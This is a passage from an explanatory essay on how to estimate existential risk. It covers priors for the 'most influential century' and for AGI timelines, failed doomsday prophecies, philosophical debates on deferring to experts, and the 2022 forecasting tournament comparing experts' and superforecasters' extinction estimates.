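Another argument for a low prior compares this century with all the others. The philosopher William MacAskill made the best-known version in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), aimed at people who believe they live at the most important moment in history. He supposed that civilisation has a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, which makes the expected number of centuries to come at least a million. If each is equally likely to be the most influential, the prior for this one is 1 in a million, or 1 in 100,000 if the most influential century must fall in the first tenth of the future.

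Raising a probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 takes a likelihood ratio of about 10,000. By comparison, a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance has a ratio of about 3. MacAskill thought that informal arguments about future technology could not be thousands of times stronger than that. The past hundred centuries included the birth of world religions, the Reformation and two world wars, and he suggested that people in at least one of those centuries would have had equally impressive reasons to think their own time decisive. If so, such reasons have a likelihood ratio of at most 100, which raises the prior only to about 1 in 1,000.

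MacAskill thought that someone who concludes that she lives in the most influential century should suspect her reasoning, just as someone who deals a deck of cards in perfect order should suspect that no one shuffled it. His complaint was not low probability alone, since every lottery result is improbable too. Current events are vivid, and people who want action on a danger have a motive to exaggerate it.

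Toby Ord, who co-wrote the study of natural extinction, replied in the comments on the post that the conclusion depended mostly on the choice of prior, and that a uniform prior was the wrong choice. He argued that when a span of time has no fixed end, later dates should get less and less weight. There is also reason to expect the decisive moment early, because extinction, or a permanent takeover by one set of values, can happen only once and prevents anything later from mattering as much. Laplace's rule is one prior of this kind. For an event that has not happened in 100 centuries of civilisation, it gives a chance of 1 in 102 for the next century, or about 1 in 2,000 if we count the 2,000 centuries of *Homo sapiens* instead. MacAskill's 1 in 100,000 is far lower than either.

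Karnofsky started from a similar point and arrived at about 1 in 1,000. People have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, the prior for any one century is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. He then pointed out that if humanity lasts for billions of years, people today are among the very first, so it would be less surprising if their time were unusually important. Humans also spent most of their past in tiny populations with hardly any technical progress, then went from the first civilisations to computers and space probes in 10,000 years.

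At that pace, he thought it reasonable to expect people to found a stable civilisation across the galaxy within the next 1,000 centuries, or to give this a 10% chance within the next 100. Either assumption gives each century about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important one for founding that civilisation. To move from that starting probability to his credence of 15–30% that this century is the most important, Karnofsky still needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of roughly 180 to 430. Starting from 1 in 100,000, he would have needed a ratio of at least 17,000.

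The weak point is the forecast about the galaxy. Someone who doubts that people will ever settle other stars has no reason to accept 1 in 1,000, and Karnofsky called it "reasonable" without trying to prove it. But his general point that centuries differ doesn't depend on the forecast, because facts that anyone can check about population, economic growth and technology already distinguish this century from others.

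The debate is about how influential a period is, which is easily confused with how dangerous it is. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, defines a period's influence as how much expected good a person can do by spending a given amount of resources directly during it. An asteroid that nobody could deflect would make a century catastrophic but not influential. If people easily prevented a war that would have ended civilisation, their century could be extremely influential even though it was entirely peaceful.

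Only one century can be the most influential, so raising the probability for one century lowers it for the others. But catastrophes that kill a large share of humanity can happen in several centuries, and every century could carry the same substantial risk. A low prior that this century is the most influential is therefore no reason for a low prior that it will have such a catastrophe.

A correction that MacAskill added in March 2020 widens the gap. He had meant that if civilisation lasts for n centuries, the prior for any one of them being the most influential is 1/n. His target was the combined claim that this century is the most influential and that an enormous future lies ahead. The corrected argument therefore doesn't count against the possibility that civilisation is about to end, because n would then be small and the future would not be enormous. Even on the narrower question of influence,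 Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, criticises both of MacAskill's main arguments and finds his definition ambiguous. MacAskill accepts that there are strong arguments for thinking this century unusually influential, and denies only that they make it likely to be the most influential of all.

### Counting from the start of an effort

When people are trying to build something, the natural reference class is the time they have already spent on it. In 2021 Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used this idea to estimate when developers would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. He called his estimates "semi-informative priors" because they use as little information about AI as possible. Karnofsky describes the method by imagining a person who went into isolation when the field began, around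 1956. Each year she has to make a forecast knowing only how long people have been trying, how many researchers and how much computing power they have used, and whether they have succeeded.

If people had tried and failed for thousands of years, success in the next few decades would be unlikely. But after only 65 years of trying, the next few decades are a large part of the whole effort, and we don't yet know whether the task takes decades or millennia. Laplace's rule, applied to calendar years without adjustment, gives a 15/81 chance, or about 19%, of success between 2021 and 2036. However, the rule also implies an even chance of success in 1956 itself, which is absurd for a task this hard. Davidson extended the mathematics to suit the problem, and his central estimates were 8% by 2036 (with a range of 1% to 18%), 13% by 2060, and 20% by 2100 (5% to 35%). Measuring the effort in researchers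 or computing power instead of years makes the starting date matter less, because most of that effort is recent.

Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* compares these figures with his own forecast of about a 50% chance, by 2060, of AI powerful enough to transform society. Going from 13% to 50% takes a likelihood ratio of about 7. That is far smaller than MacAskill's 10,000, largely because it concerns a different question. AGI could arrive without a catastrophe, so anyone using Davidson's figures as a prior for catastrophe has to multiply them by the chance that AGI would lead to one.

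These figures are now out of date. By July 2026, the list of AGI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus showed October 2032 as the forecast date for the first general AI system. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gave 2050 as its expert panel's median, using a demanding definition of AGI and assuming that it arrives before 2100.

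### Failed prophecies of doom

Many people base their prior on the record of past warnings. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists the ways industrial technology was supposed to destroy civilisation, including nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming, and ends with fear of AI. It concludes from civilisation's survival that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply". Ryan Briggs makes a similar argument about religious prophecy. He thinks warnings about AI match the old stories of a messiah and the end of the world so closely that it is probably not a coincidence.

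The record of false alarms makes a new warning weaker evidence, because a claim people make in every generation is as weak as a boast about winning the lottery. That record should also make people less confident in the habits of thought that produced the earlier mistakes. MacAskill lists trains, bicycles and horse manure among the dangers people exaggerated.

A worthless warning, however, gives the listener no reason to change her estimate. If she put the risk from engineered viruses at 1% because of what she knows about biology, learning that a prophet always predicts disaster gives her a reason to ignore him, but no reason to go below 1%. To justify a lower estimate, she would need to learn that earlier predictions failed because of a mistake that her own estimate shares. Famine predictions that failed because they ignored farmers' ability to grow more food, for example, would count against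 a new prediction that ignored it too.

Even after 100 failed prophecies, Laplace's rule gives the next one about a 1% chance of coming true, and most people would want to know about a 1% chance that civilisation will end. The true chance could be much lower, because a prophet who expects a god to end the world on a particular date has much weaker evidence than a virologist. For the same reason, the prophets' failures are weak evidence against a virologist's warning.

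Some items on the list are not failed predictions. The absence of a nuclear war does not disprove the claim that one would destroy civilisation. The history of AI also contains fewer separate false alarms than people often suppose. According to a review that Karnofsky cites, expectations of human-level AI were too high from 1956 to 1973, after which few experts discussed it as a medium-term possibility. The excitement of the early 1980s seems to have been mainly about commercial software for narrow tasks.

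*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* gives a more sweeping reply to Briggs, arguing that people can only ever observe failed predictions of the end of the world because a correct one would leave nobody to record it. On this view, doomsday preachers may be reliable for all anyone knows. Thomas's argument undermines this reply, since a long run of survival is evidence that such preachers are usually wrong. A commenter on the post makes the same point with an example in which someone tosses a coin hundreds of times and heads may turn a blue tile red. Anyone who knows how many heads there were learns nothing more about the coin from the tile's colour. The reply also doesn't apply to failed predictions of famine or war, because plenty of people would have survived to confirm them if they had come true.

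### Is danger from technology an ordinary claim?

People disagree about whether a high risk of catastrophe is an extraordinary claim because they choose different priors. Thorstad thinks it is, and calls belief in such a risk "existential risk pessimism". He says in *Epistemics* that neither a few suggestive considerations nor the fact that nothing rules it out is enough to support it.

*Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence* gives the opposite answer for AI. It argues that disaster follows from five simple premises: AI keeps improving, intelligence always helps, nobody knows how to make AI share human values, resources are finite, and nobody could stop an AI more intelligent than people. On this view, the claim that AI will be safe is the one that needs extraordinary evidence.

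One commenter objects that people always think their own beliefs follow naturally from what is known, so by this standard no claim would ever be extraordinary. The premises also need more support than they get. AI could keep improving without soon surpassing people, and another commenter points out that companies can sell only systems that respond reasonably well to their users. Even someone who gives each of the five premises an 80% chance, and treats them as independent, should give all five together only about a 33% chance. If each premise has a 50% chance, the combined chance is about 3%.

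It is much easier to defend the more modest claim that a powerful new technology could kill many people. Nuclear weapons already can, and ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks further breakthroughs will likely make even more devastating weapons possible. He explains that extinction is harder to predict because a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or have children. A person can reasonably regard the danger of mass death as ordinary and still want much stronger evidence before believing that extinction is probable.

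Thorstad's position is strongest against people who believe that the risk of extinction is very high now and that humanity has a very long future. If the risk had always been 20% per century, humanity would have had about a 1% chance of surviving the past 2,000 years. Pessimists must therefore say that the risk rose recently, which the invention of nuclear weapons makes believable. But if the risk stayed at 20% per century, humanity would also have only about a 1% chance of surviving the next 2,000 years. Anyone who expects humanity to last for millions of years must therefore also claim that the risk will soon fall by many orders of magnitude, which Thorstad counts as a second extraordinary claim. MacAskill mentions that the risk could fall because people become wiser or spread to other planets. Neither has happened yet, so there is no record from which to estimate how much either would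 reduce the risk.

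## How far should a non-expert defer?

A listener who cannot settle on a prior or judge the technical evidence for a warning can rely on someone who can. Philosophers disagree about how much of her own judgement she should then give up, and about what makes someone an expert.

### Who counts as an expert?

Worsnip's *Deference to Experts* contrasts two conceptions of expertise. On the status conception, an expert is anyone the public recognises as an authority on a subject. On the reliability conception, an expert is someone with a record of being right about it. Status is easy to see, but people who have it sometimes know less than they seem to, favour whatever attracts grants, or lie. Reliable people deserve trust but are hard to identify, because checking someone's record requires another way of knowing the right answers, and a listener who has one hardly needs the expert.

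An expert's reliability is especially hard to check for claims of catastrophe, because there is little feedback on them. At best, a listener can check the expert's related predictions, such as a virologist's predictions about ordinary outbreaks.

As a compromise, Worsnip suggests treating people with the status of experts as experts unless there are strong reasons to think them unreliable. Someone who suspects that climate scientists exaggerate to win grants, for example, needs good evidence that they do before dismissing what they say.

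Expertise also covers only the expert's own subject. Worsnip's example is an epidemiologist who knows how a virus spreads but has no special knowledge of how to weigh infections against the harm of closing schools. The same applies to the biologists who called for a halt to research towards mirror bacteria. A layperson has strong reason to believe them about immune systems but less reason to defer to them about whether the danger outweighs the benefits of the research, because that depends partly on values.

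### From advice to authority

The mildest form of deference is to treat an expert's word as one piece of evidence among others. Lackey (2018) defends this view in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* and compares experts to trial witnesses, who advise the jurors but don't dictate the verdict. Their advice can still carry enormous weight. A juror who knows nothing about gunshot residue may believe whatever a forensic scientist tells her about it, because she has evidence that the scientist is reliable. In Bayesian terms, the scientist's statement has a high likelihood ratio, and the juror has little other evidence to combine with it.

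Preemption is a more demanding view, which the philosopher Linda Zagzebski adapted from Joseph Raz's work on political authority. She holds that an expert's word replaces the listener's own reasons, and compares this to stopping at a red light because the law requires it. The driver still knows that she is in a hurry and that a fine would be expensive, but she doesn't weigh these against each other.

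Raz's main argument is that a listener will be right more often if she defers to someone more reliable. Suppose she is right about 60% of the yes-or-no questions in some field, an expert is right about 80%, and they make their mistakes independently. They will disagree on 44% of the questions, and the expert will be right in about 73% of those disagreements. The listener will be right 80% of the time if she always sides with the expert, but only 75% of the time if she trusts herself in a quarter of the disagreements, chosen without special insight.

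Lackey replies that the listener would also be right 80% of the time if she kept her own reasons but gave the expert's word enough weight to always outweigh them. Raz's argument is therefore a reason to agree with experts, but not a reason to discard everything else. Lackey adds that the listener would do even better if she followed the expert except when she knew the expert was wrong. She would, but only if she could recognise those cases. On average she is right in just 27% of her disagreements with the expert, so her feeling of certainty would have to be a very good guide to which ones.

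Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* gives a different argument for preemption. An expert has normally considered all the evidence that a layperson has, and with more skill. If the layperson adds her own reading of that evidence to the expert's conclusion, her credence will differ at least slightly from the expert's, and the difference is probably a mistake. Grundmann requires that the layperson have no reason to think that she has evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is relying on reasons from outside the field, or that the same evidence allows several equally rational conclusions.

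Grundmann thinks these conditions usually hold when a layperson consults an expert, but they often fail for forecasts of catastrophe. Careful people can start from very different priors when an event has no precedent, so more than one conclusion may be reasonable. A forecast that a technology will end civilisation depends on politics and economics as well as engineering. A layperson may therefore adopt an engineer's view of how the technology works but keep her own view of how governments would respond to it.

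Huemer (2005) goes furthest, arguing in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* that laypeople should not assess the arguments at all on most public controversies. If the experts agree, a layperson who studies the question anyway will either reach their conclusion and gain nothing, reach a different one and probably be wrong, or fail to decide and miss a belief that was probably true. If the experts disagree, she is unlikely to settle the question herself, because they know more than she does and have spent longer on it. Huemer advises suspending judgement in that case.

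A non-expert could compromise by studying both the arguments and the experts' opinions, and giving their own view a small weight. Huemer accepts that a perfect reasoner would gain from the extra information. But real people overrate their own impressions, and he thinks the small possible gain is not worth that risk. He also describes a student who has passed a critical thinking course, carefully studies an ethics question and tells a professor her answer. Few professors would adopt it on her word. If her method is too unreliable for the professor to trust, she seems to have little reason to rely on it herself.

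Huemer allows that a layperson may do better on her own than by deferring if she has good reason to believe that a question is fairly easy and that bias has kept many of the experts from seriously trying to answer it. Pointing out that experts can be biased is not enough, because laypeople can be biased too. Vaidya (2013) objects that nobody can rationally accept a claim without at least minimal critical thinking. This is a fair limit on Huemer's advice, because before a layperson can defer about a catastrophe, she has to work out who the experts are, whether they agree, and whether their agreement covers the catastrophe itself or only one step towards it.

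Suspending judgement is also easy to mistake for disbelief. Someone who suspends judgement about whether smoke from a nuclear war would cause a worldwide famine has not concluded that it wouldn't. If she has to vote on whether to store food for such a famine, she needs at least a rough estimate of how likely it is, and Huemer's advice does not give her one.

### When an expert says something absurd

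Lackey's best-known objection to preemption is that it would make people accept absurd testimony. Suppose a woman trusts her pastor on moral questions, and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces all her own reasons, she should believe him. Zagzebski had considered a similar case, in which a doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of her life, and replied that the patient can stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey answers that the patient can tell the prescription is absurd only by comparing it with other things she knows, which means weighing the doctor's word as evidence after all.

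The same problem arises when an expert says that civilisation will probably end within decades. Many listeners will find this as hard to believe as the 4,000 pills. They can count whatever makes the claim seem absurd against the expert if Lackey is right, but apparently not if preemption is right.

Grundmann defends preemption but agrees that Zagzebski's reply fails. He imagines a man who sees some objects that look red and then learns that a red light is shining on them. However red they look, their appearance gives him no reason to doubt what he heard about the light. He would need another kind of evidence, such as a report that his informant was lying. In the same way, a listener cannot use her own reasons to reject an expert once the expert's word has replaced them.

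Grundmann's solution is that an expert's word replaces only the listener's reasons from within the expert's field. The listener can still rely on logic, knowledge from other fields and what other experts think. The patient can reject the prescription because she would have heard of such doses if doctors ever prescribed them. If a weather forecaster predicts a rain of potatoes, a viewer can object that potatoes grow underground, where the wind is unlikely to pick them up.

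Grundmann finds that laypeople can reject six of his eight absurd statements in this way. The exceptions are versions of the doctor and pastor cases in which the listener lives in an isolated community and can't find out what other experts think. He accepts that it would then be rational for the listener to believe the statement, because rational beliefs can be false. A patient whose life depends on a prescription might still want a second opinion, but so might a patient whose prescription seemed normal.

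He is willing to accept this drawback because expert statements that seem absurd are often true. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a game show contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it and offers the contestant the chance to switch. In studies, about 85% of people keep their first choice, although switching raises the chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3. Experts often know things that conflict with what everyone else assumes, so some of their correct statements will sound wrong.

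A listener should therefore not reject a warning of catastrophe merely because it sounds absurd. If one volcanologist predicts an eruption that will kill everyone, the listener can point out that other volcanologists are sceptical. She can also ask how often similar warnings have been false, which is evidence about the source and requires no knowledge of volcanoes. If most volcanologists gave the same warning, she would have much less reason to doubt it. Worsnip thinks Lackey's objection is weaker against a broad consensus. It is hard to imagine nearly all genuine experts saying something plainly absurd, and if they did, it is not obvious that a layperson should refuse to believe them.

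Grundmann's reply works, but it makes preemption much narrower. Whether civilisation would survive a disaster depends on medicine, farming, engineering and politics, so no single expert's judgement can replace more than part of a layperson's reasons. On the technical steps, Grundmann would give a layperson's opinion no weight, while Lackey would give it some. Their disagreement makes little practical difference when the layperson knows almost nothing about the subject.

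### Lewis's strong modesty

Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* argues that people should defer to their equals as well as to experts, giving their own convictions no more weight than those of any one equally well-placed person.

In Lewis's main example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good at judging whether a tree is an oak. After they have shared all their reasons, Adam's credence that it is an oak is 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4. Oliver knows only these two figures and that Adam and Beatrice are equally skilled, so he has no reason to favour either of them and should settle on 0.6. If the correct credence is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.4, choosing one of those figures gives an average squared error of 0.08, while choosing 0.6 gives 0.04. Adam and Beatrice also know that they are equally skilled, so Lewis concludes that they should both move to 0.6. Adam may still find the shape of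 the leaves convincing, but he already took that into account in reaching 0.8.

Lewis concedes that simple averaging sometimes fails, and gives a counterexample from Finney. Two coins are tossed, and two people each see a different one. Both see heads, so each gives a probability of 1/2 that both coins are heads. When they hear each other's figure, they should both move to 1, because a person who had seen tails would have said 0. Averaging suits Adam and Beatrice better because they have already shared their evidence.

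When one person knows more, the shared credence should be closer to hers. Lewis compares a layperson and an expert to a sundial and an atomic clock. Someone who has read the clock learns nothing more about the time from the sundial. In practice, he advises people to find the group of experts best suited to a question, believe them if they agree, and have little confidence in any answer if they don't. He wants experts to follow this rule too, and to give most weight to their colleagues' consensus.

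People who reject expert opinion can often point to a real fault in the experts. Lewis asks them, "How are you better?" Showing that economists forecast badly doesn't help a critic who forecasts no better, and ideology can bias amateurs as well as professionals. Even when a bias affects only the experts, they may still be more accurate than their critic. Drug companies, for example, want favourable results, but they can get them more easily for drugs that work. A critic who discredits one group of experts may also find that the next-best group disagrees with her.

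Both sides of the debate about AI should answer Lewis's question. A sceptic may say that people who warn of extinction gain money and attention, and a believer may say that engineers who dismiss the danger earn their living by building the systems. Each may be right about the other's bias, but neither has shown that their own judgement is better. Lewis suggests that someone who thinks she has a decisive new argument should show it to the experts. If they don't change their minds, she should become less confident in it rather than conclude that they can't understand it.

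One objection to Lewis is that his view defeats itself. Few philosophers accept such strong modesty, so a modest person should apparently defer to them and become less modest. Lewis makes an exception for modesty itself, which he admits is inelegant, and replies that many other theories of belief also have trouble when applied to themselves. The exception looks arbitrary, but the objection does not show that people would be more accurate if they trusted their own judgement.

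A more serious objection for claims of catastrophe is that non-experts may not know which experts to ask. Lewis imagines someone in the early 1940s who wants to know whether a vastly more powerful explosive is possible. Most explosives experts would have said no, but the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. She would need to know some physics to realise she should ask physicists. Lewis suggests looking at which group changes its mind when the two groups talk, but the project was secret, so an outsider could not have followed those talks.

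Sometimes there are no experts to ask. Lewis was studying catastrophic biological risks when he wrote the essay, and the subject was so new that researchers had no settled approach to it. He recommends that a person ask whether many equally reasonable people would agree with her conclusions if they studied the question. This may make her less attached to a pet theory, but she has to imagine their answers, which may therefore repeat her own mistakes.

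Modesty can also be slow, because modest people wait for others to accept a new argument first. Lewis accepts that this makes them late to join moral revolutions, such as the recognition that slavery was wrong, but replies that it also protects them from waves of mistaken sentiment, which he thinks are more common. That may be true in general, but delay does more harm when there is little time to prevent a disaster.

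### Yudkowsky and the Bank of Japan

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues against modesty in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He thinks people can work out where institutions are likely to fail, trust their own judgement in those places, and check how well they did. He does not claim that amateurs usually know better than experts.

His chapter *Inadequacy and Modesty* also describes how a modest person would defend the Bank of Japan against his charge that it was creating too little money. Perhaps the country's ageing population made growth impossible, its debts made even slight inflation too dangerous, or the bank had reasons that outsiders hadn't thought of. Someone could defend almost any institution this way, however badly run, so such possibilities are weak evidence that the bank was right. But they show how much an amateur would have to rule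 out before being confident that it was wrong.

Yudkowsky believed that Japan's growth after the change of policy in 2013 had proved him right. Barnett's post, *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, argues that he was mistaken and that this error undermines a key point in the book. As Thorstad reports in *Epistemics*, Barnett found that output grew by about 2.0% in 2013, and that the trend did not clearly change after Haruhiko Kuroda became the bank's governor. Unemployment fell under Kuroda, but it had already been falling at much the same rate. The newspaper article that Yudkowsky cited was about jobs and did not cover real output.

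Sumner, the economist whose blog had persuaded Yudkowsky, partly supports him, since he thinks the bank's policy did raise output. Barnett's growth data don't settle whether it did, because growth might have slowed without the new policy. They also neither confirm nor refute Yudkowsky's judgement that the bank was too cautious. He could have been right about that even if the new policy was too weak to make much difference.

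The example is also a poor test of whether people should think for themselves, because Yudkowsky was relying on Sumner's judgement. Sumner himself is more modest. In a passage Lewis quotes, he says that economists should reach their own conclusions about how the economy works, but that an economist who became dictator should carry out the policy most economists favour.

Even an undisputed success would show only that an amateur can sometimes be right when an institution is wrong, which Lewis accepts. To decide how far to trust such amateurs, we need to know how often they are right. Suppose a woman disagrees with experts on ten separate questions. If she has a 10% chance of being right each time, she has about a 65% chance of at least one success that she can write about. With a 50% chance each time, that rises to 99.9%. Hearing about one success therefore favours the higher success rate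 by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5. Thorstad thinks the Bank of Japan episode illustrates the value of modesty well, but a single failure is even weaker evidence, since almost anyone who disagrees with experts ten times will be wrong at least once.

Lewis's impression, for which he gives no figures, is that successful contrarians are like venture capitalists, whose unusual bets pay off more often than chance but still usually fail. If he is right, a good contrarian's criticism should make people somewhat less confident in a consensus and more willing to investigate it, but should not usually make them abandon it.

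### If everyone deferred

Deference can make individuals more accurate while making a society worse at discovering the truth. Worsnip illustrates this with the Condorcet jury theorem, which shows that a large group can be much more reliable than its members. If 101 people are each right 60% of the time and judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If 100 of them copy the 101st, the majority will be right only 60% of the time, even though the group is unanimous.

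For the same reason, if a thousand people fear a catastrophe, or dismiss it, because they trust the same few thinkers, their agreement adds hardly any evidence beyond what those thinkers provide. Lewis complains that effective altruists and rationalists (the community around sites such as LessWrong) often dismiss outside experts while deferring heavily to a handful of their own leaders. If so, widespread agreement within these groups is weaker evidence than it appears.

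Worsnip describes other costs of deference. John Stuart Mill argued that societies find mistakes because some people are willing to challenge accepted opinions. People who always defer may never learn to judge evidence, and then they have to keep deferring. Deference also has a political cost. Access to education is unequal, so telling everyone to defer to experts often means telling marginalised people to let the privileged think for them.

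These drawbacks do not show that any particular person would be more accurate if she stopped deferring. Grundmann supposes that one of two philosophers, Bernard Williams or Philippa Foot, was slightly more reliable than the other. If the less reliable one had deferred to the other, moral philosophy would have lost a valuable debate. Grundmann replies that what a person should believe on her evidence is a separate question from what helps a field make progress.

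Lewis's solution is to keep two credences. One is a person's own impression, based only on the evidence and arguments she has examined. The other is her all-things-considered credence, which also takes other people's views into account. Suppose an engineer's own study of a new technology suggests a 20% chance of catastrophe, while 15 equally skilled colleagues give an average of 4%. If she counts all 16 opinions equally, her all-things-considered credence is 5%. She can make decisions using the 5% and still spend her career investigating the argument that led her to 20%. Lewis admits that this may be hard, and that people may need to be overconfident to spend years on a theory that is probably wrong.

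The engineer should usually give 20% when someone asks for her opinion to combine it with others. If she gives 5%, her colleagues' opinions will count twice. Anyone who surveys experts about a catastrophe should therefore say which figure they want. If some experts report their own impressions and others report what they believe after deferring, the average will give too much weight to opinions that were already popular.

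## What do experts and forecasters say, and how accurate are they?

Someone who wants to rely on others' judgement about a possible catastrophe can turn to domain experts or to superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues first identified superforecasters by scoring the predictions that more than 2,000 people made about world events. Since 2022 researchers have asked both groups the same questions about catastrophe, and the groups have given very different answers. So far, neither group's record shows that it is the better guide.

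### The tournament of 2022

Forecasting tournaments normally reward people whose predictions come true. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued that this works poorly for studying extinction, because the stakes are extreme, feedback is slow, and few short-term events are good proxies for long-term ones. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a different kind of contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), with 169 participants from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, though the two figures also appear the other way round.

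Participants made forecasts alone, discussed them with people from their own group, joined teams that mixed the groups, and saw another team's reasoning before settling on their final figures. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so they instead paid bonuses to people who both wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what other participants would say.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to 5,000 or fewer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the overall medians, and readers' comments on it add figures for particular hazards. In the rows on nuclear war and AI, the experts are specialists in that row's hazard.

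| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from nuclear war | 8% | 4% | 2 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |

The institute reported that the groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. That is true of the gap in percentage points, but for extinction the ratio between their medians is almost as large for nuclear war as for AI. Superforecasters gave lower probabilities for engineered pathogens, with medians of 0.8% for catastrophe and 0.01% for extinction.

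Members of each group also disagreed with one another. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI ranged from 0.25% to 12%. At least a quarter of the AI experts therefore gave a lower figure than the median superforecaster.

People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear war too. These hazards have little science in common, so the estimates probably reflect a general outlook as well as specialist knowledge. For example, someone who expects governments to cope badly with danger has a reason to give higher estimates for all three.

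Four months of discussion changed few minds, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think this would be puzzling if participants had weighed evidence by Bayes' rule, but less so if they were trying to confirm their existing views and no result that could embarrass them was due soon. In support, the researchers found that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other participants would be.

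Several participants blamed the format as well. One recalled working with about a dozen people, most of them under anonymous usernames, and often waiting more than a week for feedback. Another had wanted to arrange calls, because comment threads seemed too slow for such complicated subjects.

The experts were also an unusual sample of their professions, and the institute warned that those who signed up could not represent their fields. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. The 6% median for extinction is therefore the view of experts willing to spend months on the subject, and their colleagues may think differently.

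### What the first results showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. That September the institute published its first accuracy study, summarised in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields did about equally well. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile.

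Both groups underestimated progress in AI. They had forecast language models' scores on MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). They had also forecast when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a level AI systems reached in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

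| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each result between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, we could multiply these likelihood ratios to get about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better. But all four reflect the same rapid improvement in AI, so the combined ratio is much lower than 65, though still higher than 2 or 3.

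On climate technology, superforecasters were more accurate than experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts had also expected faster change than superforecasters in AI, but there it made their forecasts more accurate.

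Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. Such rules are hard to beat when many questions concern rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

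The study also tested whether people who forecast well over a few years hold different views about the rest of the century. The correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Short-range accuracy therefore gives no basis for choosing between a forecaster who puts the chance of extinction at 6% and one who puts it at 1%.

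Even a correlation would not have settled the matter, because superforecasters' success fell significantly when they made predictions more than 12 months ahead, according to Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*.

The next large set of answers is due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

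### Why the two sides disagree about AI

In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, a version of which appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025, describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were domain experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by other effective altruists. Because the organisers chose people for their disagreement, the results cannot show what experts or forecasters in general believe.

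Over eight weeks, participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million, or world output below 1 trillion dollars a year, for at least a million years.

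The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of that fall had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to politicians and the public taking notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

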